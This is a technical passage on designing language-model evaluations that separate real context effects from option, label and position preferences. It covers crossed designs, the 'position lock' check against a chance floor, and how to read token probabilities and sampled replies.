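| Choosing the proposition that contains the term in the question | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.20 | Naming the opposite term in the question |

Suppose the question is "Do you oppose what Elsa did?" and the options are "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". Averaging the results over both option orders cancels a preference for whichever option comes second. But the question contains "oppose" in both orders, so averaging doesn't cancel a preference for the option that repeats the question's wording. To cancel that, the evaluator must also ask, "Do you support what Elsa did?"

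Mistral Medium 3.5 had the strongest pull towards the named term, at 0.20. If it were otherwise undecided, it would choose the matching option 70% of the time, a preference of about 0.85 nats in log-odds. That is larger than the 0.5-nat shift from each forecast in the umbrella example.

### How large the preferences can be

In Satla and Nagaraj's label tests, the most popular label received 54% of the choices on average, compared with 25% for an even split among four labels. This may overstate the underlying preferences because the requests specified a temperature of 0, which exaggerates small ones.

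*Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a May 2026 report by the small company Crow Tech, describes an audit of 42 models that chose between ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", when neither was correct. The audit presented 30 word pairs in both orders, with and without one of 60 short context sentences, at a temperature of 0.7. It produced 48,316 usable answers from 50,400 planned trials and cost $28.60.

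The models chose the first option in 60.4% of all usable answers. Without a context sentence, the share was 75.8% in one order and 59.3% in the other, for an average of 67.5%. Testing only the first order would have overstated the position bias, because the words that came first in that order were also somewhat more popular.

Some word preferences were much stronger. With both orders combined, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.7% of the time, a log-odds of 2.3 nats, and "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% of the time. The company calls "triangle" and "oval" a neutral pair because the total split was exactly even, but opposite preferences in different models could also produce that result. The models varied widely. LFM2-24B-A2B chose the first option 82.4% of the time and had almost no word preference, while Hermes 4 405B had almost no position bias but strong word preferences.

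The audit suggests that matching words by how common they are wouldn't work well as a way to choose balanced pairs without a pilot. The more common word won in only 19 of the 30 pairs, and the gap in frequency explained about 5.5% of the variation in preferences.

A single sentence could overcome even these preferences. "The coffee was served without milk while the meeting started" raised the share of "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%. But a sentence about a nearly empty bakery case, which the author expected to favour "sweet", lowered that word's share from 90.3% to 38.3%. An evaluator can be badly wrong about which option a sentence will favour, even when the sentence is supposedly neutral.

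The audit's overall figures are more reliable than its figures for a particular model and word pair, which are each based on about 40 answers and have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. Crow Tech let an intermediary service choose which company hosted each open-weight model, and the first-option share for the same model differed by up to about 8 points between hosts. The pilot and the main test should therefore use the same host.

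A model may keep its preference for one option even when the context gives explicit numbers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on sentences about drawing a marble at random from a bag. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, "red" should have a probability of 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. On the marble problems and similar word problems, a rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models.

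GPT-4o-mini's answers also depended on the colours and their order. When the prompt named purple first and white second, the model favoured purple for all 100 combinations of counts. When white came first, it usually favoured whichever colour had more marbles. The additive model could explain this if GPT-4o-mini prefers purple to white and the first colour to the second. The two preferences would reinforce each other when purple comes first and partly cancel when white does, so the counts could decide the answer only when white comes first.

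### Position bias when the answer is uncertain

The order of the options matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested five models on 7,609 Italian questions, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer, shown in both orders. With a passage that contained the answer, Gemini 1.5 scored 93.0% when the correct answer came first and 90.9% when it came second. Without the passage, it scored 76.5% and 61.2%. In another task, picking the answer that human raters preferred, it scored 79.1% when that answer came first and 49.0% when it came second.

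Part of this growth comes from the sigmoid curve, which is steepest near 50%. The gap also grows in log-odds, from 0.29 to 0.72 to 1.37, so the curve doesn't explain all of it, although these figures pool many questions. The pattern wasn't uniform. Without the passage, the order changed Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by only about 3 points. When the models judged which of two replies was more persuasive, all five did better when the correct one came second. Labruna and colleagues call the growth in bias exponential, but they tested too few levels of uncertainty to establish its shape. Their hardest condition adds little because it had no correct answer and produced many invalid replies.

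Across 41 models and model versions and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that reordering changed answers mainly when the two leading options had similar probabilities. If we randomly pick one question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, the gap between those probabilities is smaller for the first about 85% of the time. The gap therefore helps predict which answers will change, but this doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the changes.

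Earlier research on exam-style benchmarks used this idea. In 2024, Moore and colleagues called a model's built-in probability for each answer letter its "base-rate probability". They likened its effect on MMLU scores to a student's strategy of answering A whenever unsure.

A preference for one position hides weak context effects most easily because they leave the model close to undecided. Suppose the model has no preference between umbrella and coat but favours the first option by 0.7 nats. Rain moves the log-odds by 0.5 towards "umbrella", and frost moves them by 0.5 towards "coat". After rain, the log-odds of "umbrella" are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.2 when it comes second. After frost, they are 0.2 and −1.2. Greedy decoding therefore picks the first option whatever the forecast. If each forecast moved the log-odds by 3 instead, the answers would follow the forecast in both orders.

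This also means that a pilot can miss a position preference. If the model overwhelmingly favours the umbrella, it will choose it in either order, so its answers may not show even a strong preference for the first option. Huang found an example in Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers to most of the moral dilemmas were too one-sided to show much bias. In a fitted model, the small overall bias came from two large preferences in opposite directions. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning effort set to none, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no overall bias, which is much better evidence of robustness.

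### Dropping lopsided pairs or keeping them

After the pilot, the evaluator must decide what to do with pairs for which the model strongly favours one option. Suppose there are 40 pairs, ten each with preferences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats, and the context effect is 1 nat. Testing every pair separately with 80% power takes about 30,200 sampled answers, about 60% of them for the ten pairs at 4 nats. Dropping the pairs above Fitch's limit of 2 nats reduces the total to 4,600.

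Dropping word pairs with strong preferences limits the test to options the model already treats as roughly equal, and context may affect other choices differently. In Crow Tech's audit, the five largest context effects it lists came from the five word pairs with the strongest preferences, partly because a rarely chosen word has more room to gain. Even so, a strict limit on preference strength would have removed the clearest examples of context changing the answer.

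An evaluator who drops pairs should set the limit on preference strength in advance and apply it only to the pilot data. Removing pairs because the model later gave the same answer in both contexts would select for large effects. If the pilot is noisy, some pairs will pass because they looked balanced by chance, so the evaluator should expect somewhat stronger preferences in the main test than in the pilot. When comparing models, the evaluator should keep only pairs that pass for all of them, so that every model gets the same questions.

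Changing the options in a lopsided pair is sometimes better than dropping the pair. "Raincoat" and "winter coat" might be more evenly matched than "umbrella" and "coat", though the new pair needs its own pilot. An evaluator who can read token probabilities has less reason to drop lopsided pairs, because they need no more prompts than balanced ones. An evaluator who has only sampled answers can reasonably spend most of the trials on balanced pairs and keep a few lopsided ones, with enough trials to check whether the context shifts their log-odds about as much as it does for the balanced pairs.

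## Crossing contexts, options and orders, and checking for a fixed answer

After the pilot, the evaluator knows roughly how strongly the model favours each option. To avoid mistaking that preference for an effect of context in the main test, the evaluator shows every item in two contexts that favour opposite answers, so that each option is correct once. An item built this way is called a crossed item.

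Suppose a test offered "umbrella" and "coat" only after rain forecasts. The model with b = 3 and δ = 1 would be right 97% of the time, but a model with the same preference whose answers did not depend on the forecast would still be right 95% of the time. On crossed items, this second model scores 50% on average, because its preference helps in one context as much as it hurts in the other.

The evaluator could instead give each item one context at random. This removes the bias on average, but differences between items add noise. Suppose 40 items have preferences with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and half of them get each context. Even with perfectly measured log-odds, the estimate of δ has a standard error of about 0.63, so a true effect of 1 nat reaches significance only about a third of the time. Crossing removes this noise because each item's preference appears in both log-odds and cancels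 when we subtract them.

Averaging over both option orders cancels the position preference but doesn't separate the option preference from the context effect. After rain, the log-odds of "umbrella" are b + δ/2 plus the position preference when the umbrella comes first, and minus it when the umbrella comes second. The average is b + δ/2, which is 3.5 in the example. That value could come from an option preference of 3 with a modest context effect, or from no option preference with an enormous context effect. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the frost forecast too. The smallest adequate design therefore crosses two contexts with two orders, which makes four prompts per item, or eight if the labels are also swapped.

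### Fitch's four cells

Fitch used four prompts to test whether Gemma 4-e4b follows a document because of how the prompt presents its source or because of where the document appears in it. Each prompt set an older document against a newer one. For each prompt, or cell, Fitch recorded e, the log-odds of the second word in the pair over the first, here "Waterfall" over "Agile".

Each contrast is the sum of the cells marked + in the table minus the sum of those marked −, all divided by four. The values in the last column are invented.

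| Cell | First document | Second document | Word | Framing | Position | Residual | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older: Agile | Newer: Waterfall | + | + | + | + | 1.4 |
| 2 | Newer: Waterfall | Older: Agile | + | + | − | − | 2.0 |
| 3 | Older: Waterfall | Newer: Agile | + | − | − | + | 1.0 |
| 4 | Newer: Agile | Older: Waterfall | + | − | + | − | 0.4 |

- Word preference is (1.4 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 4 = 1.2, a lean towards "Waterfall" whatever the documents recommend.
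- Source framing is (1.4 + 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.5, the gain a word gets from being in the newer document.
- Position is (1.4 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.4) / 4 = −0.3. A positive value would favour the document read last, so this model favours the first.
- The residual is (1.4 − 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.

The word preference adds 1.2 to every cell. The framing and position contrasts each add it twice and subtract it twice, so it cancels in both. A preference of 3 nats would raise all four values by 1.8 and leave both contrasts unchanged. With greedy decoding, this model would answer "Waterfall" in all four cells and seem to ignore the documents.

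The residual shows whether the word preference is the same in both document orders. Cells 1 and 3 are the same prompt with the words swapped, so their average is the word preference when the older document comes first. The average of cells 2 and 4 is the word preference when the newer document comes first. The residual is half the difference between these averages, and a value far from zero means the effects don't simply add.

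In the forecast test, a forecast of rain replaces "Waterfall is in the newer document", and the position contrast compares listing the umbrella first with listing it second. The fourth contrast shows whether the preference for a position is stronger after one forecast than after the other.

### What partial crossing gets wrong

An evaluator who ran only half of these cells could reach almost any conclusion:

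- Cells 1 and 2 swap the order but always put "Waterfall" in the newer document. Their average is 1.7, more than three times the true framing effect.
- Cells 3 and 4 also swap the order, but with "Agile" in the newer document. The average log-odds still favour "Waterfall", by 0.7, so the model seems to prefer older documents.
- Cells 1 and 4 always put "Waterfall" second. Their average of 0.9 looks like a preference for the last document, although the true position effect is 0.3 towards the first.
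- Cells 1 and 3 exchange the words but always put the older document first. Half their difference is 0.2, which is the framing and position effects added together.

Fitch made this kind of error in a pilot that lacked full crossing. Word preferences produced a swing of 1.58 nats that looked like a position effect. Fitch calls this six times the position effect in the clean data, but is comparing a full swing with a half-effect of 0.265 nats. The full position swing is 0.53 nats, so the false effect was about three times as large as the real one.

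### Fitch's items and results

Fitch began with 15 pairs of project-management terms and kept 13. Each term had to be a single token, because otherwise the probability of the first token isn't the probability of the whole answer. Fitch also applied the 2-nat limit on word preference and flagged any pair whose residual exceeded 0.50. If a pair failed in any of the ten wording conditions, Fitch dropped it from all of them. "Queue/Roster" failed the token rule and "Spec/Brief" had a residual of 0.602, so the 2-nat limit didn't exclude any pairs. The algebra works without that limit, because it cancels a constant preference of any size.

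The clearest comparison between framing and position comes from a condition where the heading and the text both presented the older document as an official guideline and the newer one as a fresh update. The effect of source framing was 1.05 nats (95% interval 0.91 to 1.26), and the effect of position was 0.27 nats towards the first document (0.14 to 0.42). Comparing pair by pair, Fitch found that framing was stronger by 0.77 nats. This margin fell to 0.32 nats when the documents also repeated a short phrase such as "is Agile". Removing the repeated phrase under neutral headings strengthened the preference for the first document by 0.40 nats, so the repetition didn't explain that preference.

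The average word preference in the clearest condition was 0.003. Fitch takes this as proof that vocabulary bias had cancelled, but strong preferences in different pairs can also offset one another in the average, because which word of a pair counts as positive is arbitrary. The cancellation comes from the four cells. The residual in that condition, 0.011, is small partly because the exclusion rule removed "Spec/Brief", which failed there. Fitch acknowledges this, and restoring the pair leaves the margin at 0.81.

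Crossing can only separate the effects of features that vary independently. Headings and document texts always changed together in this condition, so the 1.05 nats are their combined effect. The sample is one small model with 13 pairs of words from one field, so the design generalises more easily than the numbers.

### Contexts that push each way

The rain and frost forecasts push the model in opposite directions. Comparing one forecast with none needs fewer prompts, but the answers might then change just because a sentence was added, whatever it recommends. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested how much the second direction adds to a comparison with no influence.

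Their main task asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old people. Each comparison appeared without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. The seven kinds of cue included a claimed survey result, the user's own preference, and three worked examples. The researchers varied both group sizes from one to ten, used both option orders, and tested five model families with and without reasoning. They then applied the method to BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts.

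A cue changed the choice rate by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in DailyDilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue changed it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. The cue's effect often differed in strength between the two directions, even where the model had looked impartial. Among conditions whose baseline wasn't detectably different from 50%, this difference was significant in 44% on the life-saving task and 39% on BBQ. After a correction for the number of tests, the figures were 43% and 29%. On DailyDilemmas the rate was only 9%, but its options stood for different values, so a 50% baseline is harder to interpret.

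In the life-saving task, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, as did 10.5% in BBQ. The size of the baseline preference explained only about 16% of the variation in asymmetry, so a balanced pilot doesn't guarantee that two contexts will have equally strong effects.

Blandfort and colleagues measure each cue by how far it moves the log-odds towards its target. In their worked example, a model chooses the old group 40% of the time without a cue, 20% with a cue for the young, and 45% with a cue for the old. The cue for the young therefore scores 0.98 and the cue for the old only 0.20. Their sum, about 1.19, is the context effect δ. Half their difference, 0.39, is the average shift towards the young across the two cues. An evaluator who tested only one cue could have found the model easy to move or almost immovable, depending on which group the cue favoured.

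A small pilot with GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, produced a more extreme case. The model had to choose which patients to treat first after an accident, those arriving by private ambulance from a wealthy area or those arriving on foot from a bus station. Without a cue, it chose the patients on foot 47% of the time. The rate rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the patients on foot first, and to 88% when the chief preferred the ambulance patients. Comparing only the first cue with no cue would suggest obedience, with an effect of 1.57 nats in the expected direction. Comparing the two cues gives a δ of −0.54, so mentioning either preference made the model much more likely to choose the patients on foot, but which preference the chief held had a smaller effect, in the wrong direction.

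In another scenario, about visa applications, both cues backfired. The model chose applicants affiliated with a parish council 89% of the time without a cue, 11% when the office had usually favoured them, and 98% when it had usually favoured applicants from an Islamic centre. That makes δ about −6. If we scored the model by whether it followed the cue, it would be right about 6% of the time, far below chance, even though the cue clearly controls its answers. These scenarios show that such effects can occur, but each rests on one model and few prompts, so they don't establish how common the effects are.

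The no-context condition is still useful alongside the two opposing ones, because without it the evaluator can estimate δ but can't tell which context produced the effect.

### How balanced orders can hide a fixed answer

Counterbalancing, which means showing both orders equally often, stops a position preference from favouring either option. It can also make a model that never responds to the content look impartial. In the table below, A is always the top line, and the model sees the item in both contexts and both orders.

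| Model's habit | Rain, A is umbrella | Rain, A is coat | Frost, A is umbrella | Frost, A is coat | Accuracy | Share of "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the forecast | A | B | B | A | 100% | 50% |
| Always chooses the umbrella | A | B | A | B | 50% | 100% |
| Always answers B | B | B | B | B | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses | A or B | A or B | A or B | A or B | 50% | 50% |

The option shares show which model always chooses the umbrella. They can't distinguish the model that always answers B from the one that guesses, because both score 50% on both measures. Only the letters the models return can distinguish those two. A model has a position lock if it returns the same letter under both orders, whichever option that letter stands for.

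*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, gives the same warning about pooled shares. Its agent chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sales cue was weak. When the agent saw images instead of text, it chose by position so consistently that the researchers couldn't measure what an image cue was worth.

A weaker position preference hides part of the context effect. Suppose a model has no preference between umbrella and coat, a context effect of 1 nat, and a position preference that makes it choose the first of two equal options 90% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it answers "umbrella" 54.6% of the time after rain and 45.4% after frost. In log-odds, those rates differ by 0.37 instead of 1. *OSCAR* derives the general rule. If D is the difference between the shares of first and second choices when the options are equally good,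 averaging over orders multiplies a small effect by about 1 − D². Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so about 36% of the effect remains. The rule closely predicted the loss in 15 real judge models on prompts that hadn't been used to estimate their position preferences. As with pooled items, calculating the log-odds difference within each order and then averaging recovers the full effect.

If a model gives a fixed answer more often in one condition than another, this can also create a false difference between them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports an example from tests where models chose between human-written and model-written product descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favor its own descriptions 19.5 percentage points less than those by other models. But it had chosen by position on 72% of the items with its own text and on only 26% of the others. Among items where it chose the same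 text in both orders, the gap was 1.9 points in the other direction.

### Position lock in nine models

Won, Jang and Kim studied this problem directly in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values such as candour and care, with no rule that settled the matter. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. To summarise how firmly a model chose, the researchers used a concentration index:

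index = average over items of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of answers in which the model chose the first of the two values. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same value on each item, and 0 if its answers split evenly on every item. Evaluators often read a low index as a sign that a model has no firm values.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws under each option order. It therefore chose each value half the time, so P was 0.50 and the item added nothing to the index. A model that weighed the two values equally would also have scored 0.50.

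Won and colleagues counted an item as locked if the model's most common letter was the same under both orders. Six of the nine models had an index between 0.77 and 0.95 and at most 4 locked items out of 18. The other three looked much less committed and had many more locked items, so the researchers retested them through different access routes.

| Model | Original client | Provider's own interface | Reasoning enabled |
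|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34, 11 locked | 0.66, 7 locked | 0.64, 4 locked |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48, 9 locked | 0.79, 5 locked | 0.67, 3 locked |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06, 18 locked | no usable answers | 0.63, 4 locked |

The original client for the Claude models was a subscription command-line program, and DeepSeek's was a general agent program that allowed it little reasoning. The table has a gap because DeepSeek returned empty answers through its provider's interface unless reasoning was on.

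DeepSeek answered B in 95% of draws and had an index of 0.06, which would suggest almost no preferences on any dilemma. With a different client and reasoning enabled, its index was higher and it had clear preferences on most dilemmas. Won and colleagues conclude that the lower index measured a habit of answering B, but they don't treat the higher one as the model's true disposition.

It is less clear what caused the change. For the Claude models, most of the rise in the index came with the change of client, with reasoning off in both clients. Enabling reasoning further lowered the number of locked items from 7 to 4, but that drop could easily be noise, and Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers in that condition. Adding a typical agent prompt to the provider's interface changed both Claude models' answers, so a system prompt alone can matter, but it didn't reproduce the original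 client's results.

A later test varied the effort setting of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, with the dilemmas in English. The share of answers preceded by reasoning rose from 0 to 22%, while the index stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. At most one item was locked at any setting, so there was almost no locking for a change in effort to remove.

The way the evaluator extracts the letter can also make an item look locked. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 replies, but the first scoring program found an A or B in those refusals and counted it as the answer. A stricter rule, which accepted only replies that began with A or B, removed the apparent lock. The client matters too, because Opus refused 74 of 720 times through the provider's interface and never through the subscription program.

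### A correlation built into the measure

Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked items have a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this follows largely from how they defined the two quantities. A fully locked item has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so a model that locks on k of the 18 items and is unanimous on the rest has an index of exactly 1 − k/18. Any set of models that are close to unanimous on their unlocked items will therefore show an almost perfect negative correlation, and a significance test against a correlation of zero would be meaningless.

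How firmly a model chooses on its unlocked items is more informative. Opus's overall index of 0.34 combines 0.17 on its 11 locked items with 0.62 on the other 7. Sonnet's index is 0.09 on its locked items and 0.87 on its unlocked ones. But these subsets are not random samples. An item counts as unlocked when the majority letter switches with the order, which is more likely if the model has a firm preference about the content. The index for unlocked items will therefore tend to overstate how firmly the model chooses in general.

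Comparisons of direction are more reliable. A fully locked model stays at 50%, so it can't fall clearly on the opposite side of a dilemma from another model. Even after discarding every item within 10 points of 50%, Won and colleagues found GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 on opposite sides of 10 of the 18 dilemmas.

### The chance floor

A model that guesses will sometimes look locked, because its most common letter can be the same under both orders by chance. The rate at which this happens is a baseline for judging the number of locked items.

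With 20 fair draws, the probability of a 10–10 tie is the number of ways to choose 10 draws from 20, divided by the number of possible sequences: 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176. The remaining 0.824 splits evenly, so A has the majority with probability 0.412, and so has B. The probability that A wins under both orders is 0.412², and the same holds for B. Together they give

2 × 0.412² = (1 − 0.176)² / 2 = 0.339

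Ties don't count as locks, so a model that is indifferent on all 18 dilemmas will appear locked on about 6 of them. DeepSeek's 18 locked items are far above that level, and Opus's 11 are also above it (p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet's 9 are not clearly above it (p ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues draw no conclusion about that model. Four Claude models they tested later, with reasoning enabled, each had 3 or 4 locked items, too few to establish a lock.

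More draws per item, which Won and colleagues suggest would sharpen the check, won't lower the floor as long as a bare majority decides. Ties become rarer, so the floor rises to 42% with 100 draws per order and approaches 50% with more. With an odd number of draws there are no ties, and the floor is always 50%.

Won and colleagues also propose replacing the majority rule with a stricter one, which works better. For example, if an item counts as locked only when the same letter appears in at least 15 of 20 draws under each order, a guessing model would appear locked on fewer than 1 item in 1,000. However, the stricter rule misses partial locks. A model that answers A three-quarters of the time regardless of content would count as locked on only about 38% of items.

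The floor matters most when there is one draw per order, because coin flips alone would make position appear to decide 50% of items. In the data behind *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, position appeared to decide between 8% and 84% of items in 27 runs, with a median of 40%. The direction of the choices is better evidence of a position preference. Guessing would split these items evenly between the first and second text, but one model chose the first text in 92% of trials and another in only 11%.

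### Lock or indifference

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets a fixed letter differently and suggests that a model forced to choose between options it values equally may settle on A to express indifference. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car when the sum was lowered to $1,000. The researchers also found that averaging over both orders made a model's choices easier to predict from a single scale of values, which they take as strong evidence for their view.

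The improved predictions are weaker evidence than that, since averaging would also improve them if the position preference were only a nuisance. But the pattern of the choices is real. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that position bias was concentrated where the two options were close in value.

The additive model is consistent with both readings. With greedy decoding, a model locks whenever its position preference is stronger than its content preference. If the position preference is 0.2 nats, a locked model is nearly indifferent about the content, but if it is 4 nats, the model could have a considerable content preference and still lock. A lock by itself therefore only puts an upper limit on the content preference, equal to the strength of the position preference.

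A modest preference for one option can be enough to hide the effect of content on a model's answers. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Phi-3-mini answered A to a question about the energy a radiator gives off, wherever the correct answer, "heat", appeared among the four options. But "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability when it was at B, C and D respectively, and the rest went to whichever option was at A.

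Changing the strength of the content, as with the sums of money, helps show which case applies. In the forecast test, the evaluator could replace "some rain" with "heavy rain all day" and see whether the letters start to follow the option. Indifference also explains DeepSeek's results poorly, because the model would have to be indifferent on all 18 dilemmas through one client and have clear preferences on most of them through another.

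### The five-step check

Won and colleagues turn their findings into a procedure:

1. Show every item in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the most common letter is the same under both.
3. Report the share of locked items next to any measure of how firmly the model chose.
4. Set a tolerance in advance, and don't interpret a low index until the lock rate, with its margin of error, has been compared with the chance floor. Failing to detect a lock doesn't show that there is none.
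5. If the lock rate is appreciable, also report the index for the unlocked items, labelled as a result for that subset only.

In a test with crossed items, the evaluator should run the check separately for each context, because pooling the rain and frost results could hide a lock that appears after only one of them. The raw records should include the letter, the option it stood for, the order, the context and the full reply. An evaluator who stores only the chosen option can't recover the lock later.

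The check detects only whether a model keeps giving the same letter. A model that always chooses the umbrella passes, because its letter changes whenever the order does. A strong word preference can also hide a position preference, as it did in the pilot, and only swapping the labels separates a preference for the letter A from a preference for the top line. A low lock rate applies only to the client, prompt language and reasoning setting used to measure it, so the evaluator should run the check under the same conditions as the main test.

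## Choosing what to record and correcting for the baseline

A crossed test has at least four prompts per item, and the evaluator must decide what to record as the model's answer to each. This record is the readout, such as a probability, a chosen word or a share of replies.

| Readout | What it can detect | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token log-odds | Small shifts, even if the model always gives the same answer | Token probabilities, and answers that begin with different tokens | The model would normally begin its reply with some other token |
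| Likelihood of the full answer | Small shifts between answers of several words | The probability of every token in a text the evaluator supplies | Length and rival wordings change the score |
| Share of sampled replies | Shifts large enough to change some replies | Only the replies | The model gives the same reply every time |
| Answer after written reasoning | Shifts in what the model concludes after reasoning | Only the replies, but longer ones | The same as for sampled replies, at a higher cost |

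### Reading token probabilities

To get first-token log-odds, the evaluator runs the model on the prompt up to where the answer would begin and reads the probability of each permitted answer. A letter can be one token with a leading space and another without, so *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) counted both.

The log-odds can mislead if the model is unlikely to start with either answer. Minder and colleagues further trained two of their small models on a chemistry corpus. The total probability of the four answer letters then fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in one model and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the other, because both had become more likely to begin with ordinary prose. They fixed this by asking the question in plain language and scoring how the model completed "The best course of action is option". Six other openings worked about as well, raising one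 model's accuracy from 40.1% to at least 55.3%. An evaluator should therefore record the total probability of the permitted answers as well as their log-odds, and be suspicious of the log-odds if the total is low or differs between contexts.

When a model answers in the requested format, its log-probabilities and generated answers can agree closely. On 240 four-choice questions, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 92.5% by log-probabilities and 90.8% by the letters it generated.

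Many closed models don't give access to arbitrary token probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI removed this access for one of its models two days before their paper was accepted.

For answers longer than one token, the evaluator can add the log-probabilities of the tokens. Longer answers then tend to score lower, so researchers sometimes divide the sum by the number of tokens, as Hu and Frank (2024) did in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* for answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50". With crossed items, the plain sum is better because an answer has the same length after rain as after frost, so any penalty for length is part of b and cancels from δ. Dividing by length would halve any context effect on a two-token answer.

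An option list that includes only one wording of an answer also understates how likely the model is to give that answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which can express the same answer and so split its probability. In the forecast test, "coat" competes with "jacket" and "parka". The log-odds of "coat" reflect the full effect of frost if it triples the probability of all three words, but only a small part of the effect if it mainly raises "parka".

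### Counting sampled replies

When a provider hides token probabilities, the evaluator can sample many replies to the same prompt and count how many choose each option. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* used 100 replies from gpt-3.5-turbo in this way.

Counts stop being informative when every reply is the same. If 20 of 20 replies are "umbrella", the observed odds are 20 to 0 and the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a count to each side, which gives ln(20.5/0.5) = 3.7. But this result depends heavily on the number of replies, since 100 out of 100 would give 5.3. Twenty identical replies show only that the log-odds are probably above 1.8.

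The estimate of δ is just as fragile. If all 20 replies after each forecast are "umbrella", the estimate is 0, but a single "coat" after frost raises it to 1.15. With b = 4 and δ = 1, all 40 replies will be "umbrella" about 44% of the time, and no correction can recover the effect from those counts.

The evaluator can reduce label preferences by having the model write out its chosen option instead of a letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* found that when gpt-3.5-turbo did this on MMLU, its accuracy depended much less on the correct answer's position. The standard deviation across positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 points, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 67.2% to 66.7%. For the open models, the study compared the likelihoods of the option texts instead, and accuracy usually fell.

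In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put an identical dash before every option, asked for the full answer, and used a text-similarity model to match the reply to an option. They tested the method on 1,000 nonsense questions made of random words, where a model should score about 25%. Each prompt included five worked examples with the correct answer in the same position as in the test question. With lettered options, some models picked up this pattern and scored above 95%. With dashes, several fell close to 25%, though others stayed near 50%. On real benchmarks, the method cut the variance in accuracy across option orders to about a third, with little loss of accuracy.

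This method does not require token probabilities, but it does not remove a preference for the word "umbrella". Matching by similarity may also be unreliable when the options are close in meaning, such as "raincoat" and "waterproof coat".

### Answers after written reasoning

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final token is a poor measure of how often it chooses each option, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. For example, "umbrella" might have a probability of 99.9% after one line of reasoning and 0.1% after another (log-odds of 6.9 and −6.9).

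The relevant quantity is the total probability of all replies that end in "umbrella", whatever reasoning comes before. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this kind of probability from the share of sampled replies that reach a given answer, using 64 replies per maths problem in one experiment. This estimate has the same limits as other counts. With 64 replies and half a count added to each option's count, the estimated log-odds can't exceed 4.9.

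Reasoning doesn't reliably remove a preference. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, asking gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step reduced the spread across positions only from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU, and not at all on a science benchmark. The small models that Minder and colleagues trained chose the first letter about 95% of the time, with or without written reasoning. These models are old or small, and switching reasoning on can change position lock, as it did for DeepSeek. The evaluator should therefore use the reasoning setting the conclusion is meant to cover.

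### Averaging over option orders

Whichever readout the evaluator chooses, the results from the two option orders should be averaged as log-odds and only then converted to a probability. Suppose a model favours the umbrella by 1 nat and the first option by 4 nats:

| | Umbrella first | Umbrella second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "umbrella" | 5 | −3 | 1, which is 73% |
| Probability of "umbrella" | 99.3% | 4.7% | 52% |

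Averaging the log-odds cancels the position preference, but averaging the probabilities leaves it in and makes a clear preference for the umbrella look like indifference.

Yu and colleagues prove that averaging log-odds works for any number of options if each option appears in each position equally often and the position preference doesn't depend on the content. They also show that, with two options, averaged probabilities still identify the favoured option correctly, so an evaluator needs log-odds only to measure how strong the preference is.

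If the position preference depends on the content, some error may remain. Yu and colleagues show that if the average deviation for each option is at most ε, the averaged log-odds can be wrong by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.3, a measured preference of 0.5 nats could have the wrong sign. They don't estimate how large ε is in real models. In a crossed test, any part of the error that is the same after rain and after frost cancels out of δ.

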